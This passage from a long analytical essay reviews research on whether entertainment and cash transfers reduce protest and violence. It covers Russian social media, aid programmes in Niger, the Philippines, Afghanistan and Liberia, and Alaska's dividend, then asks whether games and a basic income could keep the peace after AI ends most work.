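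VK probably increased protest by making it easier to organise. In 87 of the 133 cities with protests, people had set up protest groups or events on VK, where anyone with an account could find the time and place. VK's effect was larger in big cities, where it is harder to organise by word of mouth. Protests were smaller where users were more evenly split between VK and Facebook, even though people could read about the fraud on both. If information alone had brought people out, this split should not have mattered.

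In Russia, VK increased both support for the government and protest against it. This separates approval from unrest more clearly than the East German findings, in which Western television made people more supportive of the regime without reducing protest. A fairly content user could use VK only for music, while someone furious about the fraud could use it to find several hundred people who felt the same.

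*Social media and protest participation* (2023) reports that its results held after an error in two of the control variables was corrected. It also warns that the effect may not occur elsewhere, because the protests surprised the Russian government. A government that expects protest can delete the groups or watch who joins them. In 2011 the security service asked Durov to block opposition groups, and he refused. By 2014 he had lost control of the company.

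### Limits on video games in China

In 2019, China's government limited people under 18 to an hour and a half of online games on an ordinary day. In 2021, it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The legal maximum in a week without a holiday fell from 10.5 hours to 3. Rulers who believed that entertainment kept them safe would be expected to supply as much of it as possible, above all to young men.

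Officials said the limits would prevent addiction and protect children's health. They evidently valued these aims above any calming effect of the games and did not seem to fear that millions of frustrated teenagers would cause unrest. Some teenagers got around the rules by using an adult's account, which would have lessened the loss.

The Chinese government may still see a political use in distraction, since the limits leave adults free to play, and adults are more likely than children to threaten a government. Research that Enikolopov and colleagues cite found that the government fabricates social media posts to distract people from sensitive subjects. The government also encourages Chinese platforms that replace the foreign ones it blocks. It appears to want entertainment that it can supervise, in amounts that don't interfere with school.

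## Cash transfers in conflict zones

Researchers can test the effects of material aid on unrest more directly than those of entertainment. Governments and aid agencies rarely have enough money for everyone, so they sometimes choose the villages or people who receive it by lottery, creating a randomised trial. Several such trials took place in countries with an armed rebellion or a recent civil war. Researchers measured outcomes including attacks and support for rebels, which the studies of films and games did not cover.

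### What a fighter gives up

Economists often treat the decision to fight as a comparison of gains and losses. In the simplest version, a person fights when:

g > w + b

Here g is what a potential fighter expects to gain from fighting, such as pay, loot or revenge, minus the value he puts on avoiding the risk of death or prison. His opportunity cost of fighting is w + b, where w is the wages he would lose and b is the benefits he would lose.

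Suppose a farm labourer earns $40 a month and receives no benefits. Joining a rebel group would be worth $50 a month to him, so he joins. The government then starts paying every adult $20 a month, whatever they do:

if he fights: 50 + 20 = $70

if he works: 40 + 20 = $60

He keeps the payment whether he farms or fights, so b remains zero and fighting still leaves him $10 better off. If rebels lost the payment, he would get $50 from fighting and $60 from farming, so he would stay on the farm.

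This works only if the government can tell who the rebels are. If officials identified one rebel in four, joining would cost the labourer an average of $5 a month in lost benefits. He would still join, because $50 is more than $40 + $5. Officials would have to identify more than half of the rebels to change his mind.

An unconditional payment can still calm the recipient by relieving hardship, as the Roman dole did. He might also spend it on tools that raise his earnings to $55, which would give him more to lose.

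There is good evidence that wages affect conflict. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) cites research finding that good rainfall reduced conflict in Africa and high world crop prices reduced it in Colombia. Both raise farm earnings. A man who leaves his fields to fight loses those earnings, but he wouldn't necessarily lose a cash transfer.

### How money can attract violence

Cash transfers can also increase what armed groups gain from fighting. If a programme gives $20 to each of 100 households on the same day, an armed gang could take up to $2,000 by raiding the village that evening. The gang may come from somewhere else and have no benefits to lose.

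Rebel leaders may also attack a programme because they expect it to succeed. Villagers who think well of the government are less likely to feed rebels and more likely to tell soldiers where the rebels are hiding. The leaders can therefore have reason to sabotage a popular programme early, even if there is nothing to steal. In an article for Policy Matters, Crost quotes a warning from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that "insurgents strategically target government efforts to win over the population."

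Food aid is especially vulnerable to looting because someone has to transport it and hand it out. Nunn and Qian, cited by Crost and colleagues, found that American food aid increased conflict in the countries that received it. Roman grain was much safer to distribute than food driven through rebel territory because it came by ship to a capital that the state controlled.

### A lottery among Niger's villages

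The largest trial was in Niger, one of the poorest countries in the world. In *Cash and Conflict*, Premand and Rohner (2024) studied a World Bank-funded government programme that reached about 100,000 households between 2012 and 2019. Each household received 10,000 CFA francs a month (about $16) for two years, or about 11 percent of its consumption. The payments had no conditions, but they came with parenting advice and help with earning a living. An adult woman, usually the first wife of the head of the household, collected the money.

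Officials first chose the poorest communes, which are districts of several villages, then drew lots among the villages in public, with chiefs and local authorities watching. Of the 3,891 villages in the study, 1,190 received the programme at some point. Premand and Rohner compared villages that were receiving payments with other villages in the same commune in the same year. In the four years before the payments started, the two groups were equally likely to experience violence.

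The conflict records come from GDELT, a database of events reported by news media and aid organisations. Premand and Rohner matched each severe event, such as an armed attack, to the nearest village. In an average year between 2006 and 2021, 0.458 percent of villages had at least one. The payments raised this by 0.63 percentage points, so for every 1,000 villages:

ordinary year: about 5 villages with a severe event

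additional villages during the payments: about 6

The risk roughly doubled, but only to about 1 percent a year. The margin of error for the increase runs from about 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The chance of a severe event within 10 kilometres of a village also rose, by 1.7 percentage points from an average of about 6 percent, but this estimate is less certain.

Foreign rebel groups account for much of the increase. Events involving terrorism rose by 0.41 points, and those that also involved foreign groups rose by 0.34. The most prominent of these was Boko Haram, a jihadist organisation based in Nigeria. Terrorism by domestic groups hardly changed. There was no clear increase between 2012 and 2014, when few jihadists were operating in Niger, but an increase of about 1 point between 2015 and 2018. The violence rose in the second year of payments and returned to normal after they ended.

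The opportunity-cost model explains little about these attackers, because a Boko Haram fighter who crosses the border does not receive the payments and so can't lose them. Sabotage is a more plausible motive, because the prime minister's office ran the programme and jihadists were already attacking schools, health centres and aid workers. The attackers may also have wanted the cash, but Premand and Rohner had no reports of such thefts and could not establish why any particular attack took place.

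The payments do not seem to have affected quarrels among villagers. In a survey of 3,500 households two years into the programme, people in villages with payments reported about as much conflict within families, within the village and with neighbouring villages as people elsewhere. But the survey took place before jihadist attacks became common, and it was probably too small to detect a change in something as rare as an armed attack.

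The increase also depends on the source of the conflict data. Premand and Rohner repeated the analysis with ACLED, another widely used database, and found a much smaller increase that could easily be due to chance. ACLED records fewer events in Niger, so it may simply miss some of the attacks. But journalists might also be more likely to hear about an attack, or to name the right village, in a place with a government programme. If so, GDELT would exaggerate the effect. The number of events behind the result is small in any case:

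1,190 villages × 2 years × 0.0063 ≈ 15 additional cases of a village having a severe event in a given year

The payments did not bring peace, but they reduced poverty and increased consumption by about 10 percent on average. The risk of attack is not a strong argument for stopping them. Premand and Rohner calculate that a conflict event would have to do between 59 and 166 times as much harm as the payments did good for the two to cancel out.

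### Two programmes in the Philippines

The Philippines has had several long-running rebellions. The largest rebel force in the 2000s was the New People's Army, a communist group with about 7,000 fighters. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front fought for a separate Muslim state in the south. During these conflicts, the government's social welfare department ran two large anti-poverty programmes. One seems to have increased violence, and the other seems to have reduced it.

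The programme that increased violence, KALAHI-CIDSS, began in 2003 and paid for small infrastructure projects. Each participating municipality received about $6,000 per village. Villagers met to propose projects, then elected representatives to decide which to fund. For six months before the programme began, officials explained it to residents and asked municipalities to sign up.

Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province were eligible, so Crost and colleagues could compare places just above and below the cut-off. In a province with 20 municipalities, for example, the fifth-poorest was eligible and the sixth-poorest was not, although they were probably much alike. According to military records, eligible municipalities near the cut-off had about one more casualty a year while the programme was active. The average was 0.94, so the number roughly doubled. There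 had been no difference in the year before preparations began.

Most of the additional casualties were soldiers and other government forces attacked by rebels. The increase was concentrated in the six months of preparation, with 0.25 to 0.39 additional casualties per municipality per month. After that, the effect was five to ten times smaller and usually indistinguishable from zero.

This timing suggests sabotage, because the government had not yet paid out any money and municipalities could still withdraw. Several did, and the department dropped others because it feared for its staff. Criminal gangs without political aims did not become more violent, although they had as much reason as the rebels to steal the funds. Crost and colleagues note that the rebels might instead have been trying to frighten officials into paying them off later, but they favour sabotage in the version published in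 2014.

As in Niger, another data source gives a different answer. Arcand and colleagues (2010) used newspaper reports and found that the same programme reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts. Crost and colleagues think the newspapers missed many incidents, and the army's own records are much more detailed. Soldiers could have misreported who started a fight, but they could not easily have misreported their own dead to their commanders.

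The other programme, Pantawid Pamilya, paid poor families the equivalent of about $200 to $370 a year if their children went to school and were vaccinated, and if pregnant women had regular check-ups. The World Bank ran a trial in 130 villages, half of which began receiving payments in 2009 and half in 2011. About half the households in these villages were poor enough to qualify.

Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, compared military records from 2009 and 2010 for villages with and without payments. The villages with payments had about 0.10 to 0.12 fewer conflict incidents a year. This is a large effect, since the villages had averaged about 0.1 incidents a year before the trial, although violence had been rising. The army also judged that rebels had less influence in the villages with payments.

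Again, few events lie behind the result:

65 villages × 2 years × 0.10 to 0.12 ≈ 13 to 16 fewer incidents

The 2016 article, *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence*, places the fall in violence in the first nine months. It makes a more cautious claim about neighbouring villages because it could not rule out that the rebels had moved to villages without payments. If they had, the payments would have moved the violence without necessarily reducing it, and comparing villages with and without payments would exaggerate the effect.

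### Visibility and delivery

Crost and colleagues think the Philippine programmes had different effects because the aid reached people in different ways. The country and the department in charge were the same, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. The village projects required public meetings and building sites, which rebels could attack, and the long preparation gave them time to plan. Most of the cash went electronically to families' bank accounts, so rebels had no meeting or delivery to attack. Rebels reportedly disrupted the village projects in several places, but there were no reports of them disrupting the cash programme.

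The table shows how the three programmes compare.

| Programme | Aid | Delivery | Effect on violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KALAHI-CIDSS, Philippines | Village infrastructure | Public meetings and building work | About 1 more casualty per municipality a year |
| Pantawid Pamilya, Philippines | Cash with conditions | Mostly bank transfers | 0.10–0.12 fewer incidents per village a year |
| National cash programme, Niger | Cash without conditions | Payments in cash | 0.63 points more villages with a severe event a year |

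The programme in Niger differed from Pantawid Pamilya in at least three ways that could matter. It had no conditions, it paid in cash instead of by bank transfer, and many of the attackers came from abroad. Two trials are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Conditions alone are probably not enough to stop transfers from increasing violence, because Weintraub (2016), whom Premand and Rohner cite, found that killings increased under a conditional cash programme in Colombia.

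It is also unclear whether Pantawid Pamilya worked by raising the opportunity cost of fighting. The official conditions concerned children and pregnant women, but some families seem to have thought they would lose their payments if a member joined the rebels. An official told Crost and colleagues that in Basilan, a violent southern province, wives had pressed their husbands to hand in their guns in case they counted as evidence against the family. This is what the model predicts when b is greater than zero, but it is a single story from someone who helped run the programme. The payments also increased support for politicians in office, so villagers may have given the army more information about the rebels, and the data cannot be used to distinguish this explanation from the first.

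### Cash and job training in Kandahar

To find out whether the money changed recipients' loyalties, researchers need to ask them, because attack counts don't measure loyalty. Asking is difficult where someone could be killed for giving the wrong answer.

Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, studied 2,597 young men and women in and around Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2016, when the Taliban were still fighting the government. Their average age was 20, about half had fled fighting, and more than three quarters had earned nothing in the previous month after expenses. The aid organisation Mercy Corps offered randomly chosen participants three or six months of job training. The researchers also randomly chose who would receive a single payment of $75, about four months' wages for an unskilled labourer, but because of a clerical problem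 only 1,168 participants could enter this draw. Participants therefore got training, cash, both or neither.

To protect people who admitted to sympathising with the Taliban, the interviewers used a spinner that only the respondent could see. One sixth of it told the respondent to say yes, one sixth to say no, and the remaining two thirds to answer truthfully. A yes therefore revealed nothing certain about any individual, but the researchers could still estimate the true share in a group. For example, if 30 percent of a group said they would shelter Taliban fighters, the calculation would be:

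(0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 0.20, or 20 percent

They also asked people about various policies and randomly varied whether the question named the government or the Taliban as a supporter. If people liked a policy less when the question named the Taliban, they took this as a sign of opposition to the Taliban.

Two weeks after the payment, cash had increased support for the government by 12.8 percentage points on the policy questions and 9.6 points on the spinner questions. Eight months later, this gain had disappeared. Among people who had received cash without training, willingness to help the Taliban rather than the government was 10.8 points higher than among those who had received neither, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 20 points. Cash recipients were also angrier with the government and had more disputes with the police and local leaders.

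Job training alone had no clear effect on loyalty, but it seems to have changed how people responded to the cash. After eight months, the effect of cash was 16.7 points more favourable to the government among people with training than among people without it. Most of this gap reflects the swing towards the Taliban among those without training:

effect of cash without training: 10.8 points towards the Taliban

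effect of cash with training: 10.8 − 16.7 = −5.9, or about 6 points towards the government

So the evidence that cash without training backfired is stronger than the evidence that cash with training won lasting support.

Higher incomes can't explain either change, because the cash did not raise them. Almost half the recipients spent most of the money on housing, and fewer than one in twenty put it into a business. Lyall and colleagues suggest that aid instead changed what people believed about the government. People who attend classes in a government building for months and then receive money may conclude that the state is competent and plans to stay, while those who receive only a single payment may have high hopes and feel abandoned when nothing follows. This is plausible, but the researchers developed part of the explanation after designing the trial.

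The programme also did little to raise the opportunity cost of fighting. Lyall and colleagues point out that a Taliban fighter could have kept the $75 and carried on fighting. Classes took up at most six hours a day, so he could also have trained as a motorcycle mechanic while still fighting. The trial measured what people said they were willing to do, but not whether any of them fought.

### Cash and therapy in Monrovia

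*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial in Liberia that followed 999 young criminals in the capital, Monrovia, who were already violent. About a third were former fighters. The country's civil wars had ended in 2003, but the government and the United Nations worried that men like these might join riots or become mercenaries.

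Half the men, chosen by lot, were offered eight weeks of group therapy. It taught them to control their anger, plan ahead and see themselves as ordinary members of society. The instructors were mostly former fighters or criminals who had been through a similar programme. A second lottery gave some men $200 with no conditions, so about a quarter received both therapy and cash, a quarter only therapy, a quarter only cash and a quarter neither.

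The researchers combined theft, drug dealing, fighting, carrying weapons and similar behaviour into a single index. The table gives the change in this index, in standard deviations, compared with men who received neither. Negative numbers mean less crime and violence.

| | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
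| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Cash alone had no clear effect at any point. Most recipients used it to start small businesses, such as street trading, and were considerably better off after a month. This should have raised the opportunity cost of crime, but they did not clearly commit fewer crimes even then. Within a year, most of the businesses had failed because of theft, illness, bad weather or seizure by the authorities.

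Nearly all of the one-year effect of therapy with cash remained after ten years, when men who had received both reported about half as many thefts and robberies as men who had received neither. The researchers had asked 30 scholars who had cited the one-year results to predict the ten-year ones, and the average forecast was that only a third of the effect would remain. The result for therapy alone is less certain, and the difference between therapy alone and therapy with cash could be due to chance.

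Blattman and colleagues suggest that the cash helped because it gave the men time to practise what they had learned. Men who can pay for food and a room for a few months have less need to return to stealing while they get used to a different life. If this is right, money can reduce violence even without giving men much to lose, but only when something else has already made them want to change.

The benefits were concentrated among the quarter of men who had been most violent at the start, with little effect on the rest. Trying to buy peace by paying everyone would therefore send most of the money to people who were never likely to fight.

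All these results are self-reported. A year after the programme, a Liberian researcher spent several days getting to know some of the men and found that their survey answers about theft, drugs and similar matters were accurate about 80 percent of the time. Men who had received therapy were no more likely to hide such behaviour. The programme did not clearly reduce deaths. By the ten-year survey, 103 of the 999 men had died, about a quarter of them violently, mostly killed by mobs who suspected them of stealing.

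### Ugandan grants and the opposition

People may not reward a government for giving them money, even when it makes them much better off. In 2008, Uganda's government invited groups of young people to apply for grants to start businesses. It chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random and gave them nearly $400 per person. Four years later, members of these groups were 17 percent more likely to be in work and earned 38 percent more than members of the other groups.

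*Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018) found that the recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party. If anything, they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition.

One possible reason is that recipients credited someone else for the grants. Working in groups may also have drawn them into politics. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017) put more weight on financial independence in the working paper. Poor Ugandans often depend on favours from politicians, which they could lose by openly supporting the other side. A tailor with her own sewing machine and regular customers needs these favours less, so she can wear an opposition T-shirt to the market.

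The grant raised people's wages, which should have made them less willing to risk a riot or a rebellion. But it also reduced what they could lose by opposing the government peacefully, which reverses the opportunity-cost argument. Both effects could occur in the same person, because campaigning for an opposition party is civic participation, not unrest.

How the money was paid may explain why the Philippine programme increased support for politicians in office and the Ugandan one did not. Filipino families expected more payments as long as the programme continued, and may have worried that a new government would end it. The Ugandan groups had already received their money. A government that wants loyalty rather than prosperity therefore has a reason to pay people in instalments it can stop, as some oil states do with public jobs and subsidies.

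### When money calms

Reliable evidence from countries at war is still scarce. Lyall and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Zürcher that found few rigorous studies of economic aid in wartime, and most of the trials described here cover one programme in one country. The larger body of research suggests that security matters. Premand and Rohner cite Sexton (2016), who found that aid in Afghanistan helped against the insurgency only in areas the government already controlled. In Iraq, small projects reduced violence when the American army carried them out alongside its patrols. Troops can protect projects from sabotage, and small projects give rebels less time to plan an attack.

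Paid work may raise the opportunity cost of fighting more than cash does. India guarantees rural households a certain amount of paid public work. Fetzer (2020), also cited by Premand and Rohner, found that this guarantee stopped bad harvests from leading to conflict, and that violence stayed lower. A labourer whose crops have failed has little to lose by joining a rebel group, but the guarantee lets him earn a wage instead, and he has to turn up to get it. However, a public works scheme in Côte d'Ivoire did not reduce crime.

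Cash transfers are most likely to reduce violence when they reach people who might otherwise fight, when those people expect to lose the money by fighting, and when armed groups cannot easily steal it or attack those who deliver it. Pantawid Pamilya came closest to meeting these criteria and is the only one of the large programmes here that clearly coincided with fewer attacks. An unconditional payment may prevent a bread riot but is much less likely to stop an organised rebellion, whose leaders may see a popular payment as a threat.

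## Would entertainment and cash keep the peace if most people had no work?

Proposals for life after AGI often resemble Juvenal's bread and circuses. The state would pay everyone a basic income, a regular sum with no conditions, and absorbing entertainment would fill the hours that work used to take.

### Drugs, games and a basic income

In *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from his book *Homo Deus*, the historian Harari (2017) asks what people would do if algorithms could do almost everything better. He thinks new technology will probably make it possible to support people who don't work, but wonders what would keep them content. "One answer might be drugs and computer games," he writes, and he imagines people spending more and more time in virtual worlds that are more exciting than real life. He isn't recommending this, and thinks it would be fatal to the liberal belief that human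 life and experience are sacred.

Miessler expects governments to hire AI companies to make games that people could "build their lives inside of", because he thinks a basic income would not be nearly enough to calm people in a very unequal economy. The games would provide an "alternative meaning loop" for people who can no longer get ahead by working hard. He rules out social media because it can make people believe they are unhappy and drive them to violence.

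Entertainment and cash could plausibly keep the peace. Cash removes hunger and the fear of eviction, and a good game offers goals, teammates and a rank to be proud of, which some jobs don't. If rulers still had to worry about unrest at all, they would only need to keep too many people from being angry at once.

### Employment in late 2026

Nobody has tested the proposal, because no country is close to living without work. American unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Some 59.3 percent of adults had a job, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

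AI has had a visible but small effect on jobs so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend. The layoff count excludes jobs that companies never advertised, and the construction work will end when the data centres are finished.

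Goldman expects more disruption later, mostly in recessions. In Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, the bank's forecast is that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, while slower hiring reduces employment by another 3 percent. Even if all of this happened at once and nobody found a new job, the share of adults in work would be:

59.3 × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 52 percent

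This forecast assumes that AI raises productivity by 15 percent, which is presumably far less than AGI would. But even AGI might not end work. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, the economist Cowen expects that many jobs will still require humans and that people will have more leisure instead of mass unemployment. If he is right, the existing evidence is more useful, because it comes from people who had some free time and a job to go back to.

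### One evening and every evening

The most reliable evidence that entertainment reduces violence concerns a few hours at a time. In the American film study, each additional million viewers of violent films reduced that evening's assaults by about 1.2 percent. It is tempting to think that a year of such evenings would add up to a peaceful society, but percentages from different evenings can't be added together:

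an extra million viewers on one evening: 1.2 × 1/365 ≈ 0.003 percent fewer evening assaults that year

an extra million viewers on every evening: 1.2 percent fewer

To do better, the entertainment would have to reach more people. Suppose that each further million viewers prevented 1.2 percent of the assaults that remained. Halving evening assaults would then take 57 million extra viewers every night:

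0.988⁵⁷ ≈ 0.50

Halving the number of assaults would take an audience of about 57 million, which was about a fifth of the American population at the time of the study. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that each additional million viewers would have the same effect, and many of the last million would never have hit anyone anyway.

The effect also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. Violent films reduced violence partly because the cinema kept young men out of bars. A man with no job can drink during the working day, even while playing a game at home. If absorbing entertainment were always available, one more game might make little difference, as with Sunday football in Chicago, but taking all of it away might make a large difference.

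Work itself keeps people off the street. A warehouse job occupies a young man for eight hours a day, gives him a reason to go to bed on time and puts him among colleagues who notice if he turns up drunk. Entertainment would have to replace all of this before it could make a workless society calmer than the present one.

### How young men use their free time

American time diaries show how much of that gap games have filled so far. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) used diaries in which people recorded everything they did on one day. The figures below cover men aged 21 to 30, excluding full-time students under 25. Recreational computing includes video games, social media and browsing for pleasure.

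| Hours of recreational computing a week | 2004–2007 | 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Men with jobs | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Men without jobs | 5.4 | 12.0 |
| All | 3.3 | 6.1 |

Young men without jobs therefore spent 7.1 hours a week more on this than young men with jobs. In the later period, the average for all young men was 36.6 hours of paid work a week, and 85.5 percent of them were employed, so those with jobs worked about 43 hours:

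7.1 ÷ 43 ≈ 17 percent

For the men without jobs, games and other computer leisure took up only about a sixth of the time a job would have. They also socialised less than men with jobs, for 6.8 hours a week compared with 7.7. The two groups surely differed in other ways, so these figures don't show what would happen to a typical worker who lost his job.

Aguiar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether better games had led young men to work less. Young men's recreational computing rose by about 60 percent between the two periods, but some of that increase could have come from working less, because people with more free time do more of most things. To separate the effect of free time from that of better games, the economists compared groups of workers whose free time had changed by different amounts, for instance because the 2008 recession hit their state or industry harder. Among young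 men, 1 percent more leisure went with about 2.5 percent more recreational computing. The increase in leisure therefore explained 22 percentage points of the rise, and the economists attributed the other 38 to better games and computers.

They then estimated that this improvement had reduced young men's working hours by 2.2 percent, or about 50 minutes a week, which is nearly half of the total fall over the decade. The estimate depends on assumptions about how readily people change their hours when leisure becomes more attractive, but it is good evidence that entertainment can draw people away from paid work, at least a little.

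The same figures give a rough idea of what might happen if all of young men's working time became leisure. They had 63.4 hours of leisure a week and worked 36.6, so they would have 100:

6.1 × (100 ÷ 63.4)^2.5 ≈ 19 hours of recreational computing a week

The 19-hour figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and men who actually had no job spent only 12 hours a week on games. Even at 19 hours, a young man would have 81 hours of other leisure each week. Much better games would raise the figure, and Miessler's proposal depends on games far more absorbing than those of 2017.

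One finding is more encouraging for the proposal. Zuegel's *Kinky labor supply and the attention tax* cites Aguiar and Hurst's observation that young men reported being happier even though their wages had stagnated, fewer had jobs and more lived with their parents. Living with parents is a kind of private basic income, so these men come fairly close to what Miessler has in mind. However, most young men still had jobs, and their average happiness may not reflect that of the men who didn't. Happiness also doesn't reliably predict unrest, as events in East Germany showed in 1989.

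### Keeping politics out of the game

Miessler's objection to social media is sound. A feed that mixes jokes with evidence of corruption, as TikTok's did in Nepal, can amuse and anger people within the same minute.

But games would be hard to separate from politics. Aguiar and colleagues link the boom in gaming partly to the consoles of 2005 and 2006, which let people play together online, and to shared games such as *World of Warcraft*, which had 10 million monthly subscribers by 2010. Contact with other players helps make these games absorbing, but it also gives people a way to organise, as Discord did in Nepal. A government could ban private chat, but that would make the games duller and annoy many players.

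Entertainment with no political content can still have political effects. Like Berlusconi's early television, it might produce a public that takes little interest in politics but is easily won over by someone who promises to remove the government.

People who spent most of their lives in games would also share a new grievance whenever something went wrong with the games. If a contractor's servers failed for a week, or a new owner ruined a game, tens of millions of people with nothing else to do would be angry about the same thing. Similarly, East Germans protested when officials ordered the removal of their shared satellite dish.

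### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the nearest thing to a permanent basic income. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly share of the earnings of a fund built from oil revenue. In *Universal Cash and Crime*, Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020) studied the payments' effects using daily police reports from Anchorage, the state's largest city, between 2000 and 2016.

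Most of the money arrives in the first week of October, and the amount depends on five years of investment returns, so neither the date nor the sum is a response to local crime. *Universal Cash and Crime* could therefore compare the days after the payment with other days. According to its abstract, incidents involving drink or drugs rose by 14 percent on the day after the payment and by 10 percent over the next four weeks. Property crime fell by 8 percent, and violent crime did not change.

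These changes are small when spread over a whole year:

8 percent × 28/365 ≈ 0.6 percent less property crime a year

ISER's *PFD study shows little impact on crime* (2019), a summary by the research institute where the three economists worked, gives the same figure for property crime and reports an increase of about 1 percent in substance abuse. It also suggests paying the money in several instalments, because larger payments led to more substance abuse but no greater fall in theft.

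The results are evidence against the fear that giving everyone money causes a crime wave, but they are less useful for judging whether it keeps the peace. The fall in theft suggests that some people steal because they are short of money, but the payment did not reduce violence, which matters more to anyone worried about riots. The comparison could also miss a lasting effect, because if Alaskans are calmer all year knowing that the dividend is coming, crime will be lower in both June and October.

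The dividend is also much too small to live on, averaging $1,600 a year per person over the period. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* finds that it had no effect on overall employment and increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Alaskans receive the dividend on top of their wages, so their experience can't show how people would behave if it replaced those wages.

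### Money in place of a career

The same limitation applies to the trials in poorer countries. Families in Niger and young people in Uganda received money on top of whatever they earned, and it made them better off. A basic income after AGI would go to many people who had just lost a larger income. For example, a bookkeeper who earned $4,000 a month and now receives $1,500 has lost more than 60 percent of her income, and she is likely to compare the payment with her old salary.

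A very productive automated economy might be able to pay her $6,000, but she would still lose her profession, the prospect of promotion and the respect of people who relied on her work. None of the cash trials measured how people react to that kind of loss. Games might make up for some of it, since a player can rise through the ranks and lead a team. But a rank in a game may mean little to her if everyone knows the government paid for the game to keep her busy.

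People with no wages and an unconditional income would lose almost no income by rioting, so little except the risk of injury or prison would deter them. A government could add a deterrent by stopping payments to anyone who rioted. Because rioters would have no other income, this would be a more severe threat than most employers can make today. But it would also give people a new reason to hate the government, especially if bystanders lost their payments too. The payments would also no longer be a basic income in the usual sense, because people could lose them for bad behaviour.

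Cash would still prevent bread riots, as the Roman dole probably did, and people with no work would be desperate without it. It is much less likely to satisfy people who complain that they have no say in government.

### Entertainment made by AI

Existing games and films may be a poor guide, because AI could produce something far more absorbing. A studio makes one game for millions of people, whereas an AI system could write a story around a single player, change it when she gets bored and continue it indefinitely. Kommers and Holtzman (2026) argue in *AI as Entertainment* that entertainment will become a primary business for the large AI companies, because it is unclear whether selling tools for work will earn enough to repay their enormous investments.

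They point out that many people already use AI for fun, although most of their figures are from 2025. Character.AI, where users chat with invented or famous characters, had an estimated 20 to 28 million monthly users that August, about 53 percent of them under 25. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that spring, 73 percent had tried an AI companion, and just over half used one at least a few times a month. Entertainment was the most common reason, given by 30 percent. In Britain, a quarter of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 said they used chatbots just for fun or escapism.

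Kommers and Holtzman also describe a study that followed people for five weeks as they used AI. Their motivation to use it for practical tasks rose by about 20 percent and levelled off after the first week. Their motivation to use it for entertainment rose for longer, by about 30 percent, before levelling off. People seem to tire of AI entertainment more slowly than one might expect of a novelty, though five weeks is short and the participants received a daily prompt to use the system.

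These figures show that AI entertainment is popular, but not that it is more absorbing than other kinds. Someone who chats with an invented character a few times a month is far from living in a virtual world. Time-use diaries would be better evidence if they showed that AI had increased the total time people spend on entertainment, as games did for young men, instead of replacing other programmes and games.

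AI might also make the proposal more workable by filling a player's team with artificial companions that are always available and never lose their tempers. She would have the pleasure of company without meeting anyone who might invite her to a demonstration, so the government would no longer have to choose between a dull game and one that helps people organise. Kommers and Holtzman report that researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute found that a third of 2,028 people in the country had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. If artificial friends largely replaced human ones, unrest might become harder to organise even if people were no happier. In Java, however, people in villages that lost community groups after television channels arrived also trusted their leaders less.

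### Lawyers without work

Games and cash could satisfy most people and still fail to keep the peace because of the rest. The Bureau's figures imply that the United States has about 279 million adults. If 99 percent of them were satisfied, about 2.8 million would not be, and the danger they posed would depend on who they were.

Turchin, who studies why societies break down, argues in an essay about ChatGPT that poor and angry people do not make revolutions without leaders and organisation. He says these come from "counter-elites", ambitious and educated people whom the existing order has shut out. Without them, he thinks, discontented workers can do little more than vote for populists. He thinks an oversupply of young people with advanced degrees was the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011.

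Earlier machines mostly replaced manual workers, but AI threatens graduates. Turchin worries most about lawyers, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates who reported a salary earned around $190,000 a year and about half earned around $60,000, with hardly anyone in between. Many owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites an estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work, which would leave many more law graduates without the careers they had borrowed to enter.

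Turchin doesn't discuss games, but his argument poses a problem for Miessler's. A woman who went to law school because she wanted to run for the Senate is unlikely to be satisfied with commanding a fleet in a video game. She also has the skills to write a manifesto, raise money and find a legal way to hold a march. Early evidence from the labour market weakly supports Turchin. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young technology workers has risen slightly and is now higher than among technology workers in general.

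However, one weakness in his historical evidence is that lawyers also lead parliaments and political parties, so a list of revolutionary lawyers doesn't show that a surplus of them causes revolts. The number of American lawyers per head more than doubled in 40 years without a revolution. AGI would also create an unusual situation, because graduates would not be losing good jobs to other graduates. Some might feel less cheated if nearly everyone's career had ended, while others might compete more fiercely for political office because few other important positions would be left.

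Readers of the essay made other objections. One argued that the United States and Britain have too few young people for a revolution and no story about a better future to unite them. Turchin agreed that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages had begun to fall, but said age is not the most important cause of instability. Another reader thought violent revolution probably requires hunger, which a basic income would prevent. A third answered that the United States fought its bloodiest war, the Civil War, without a famine.

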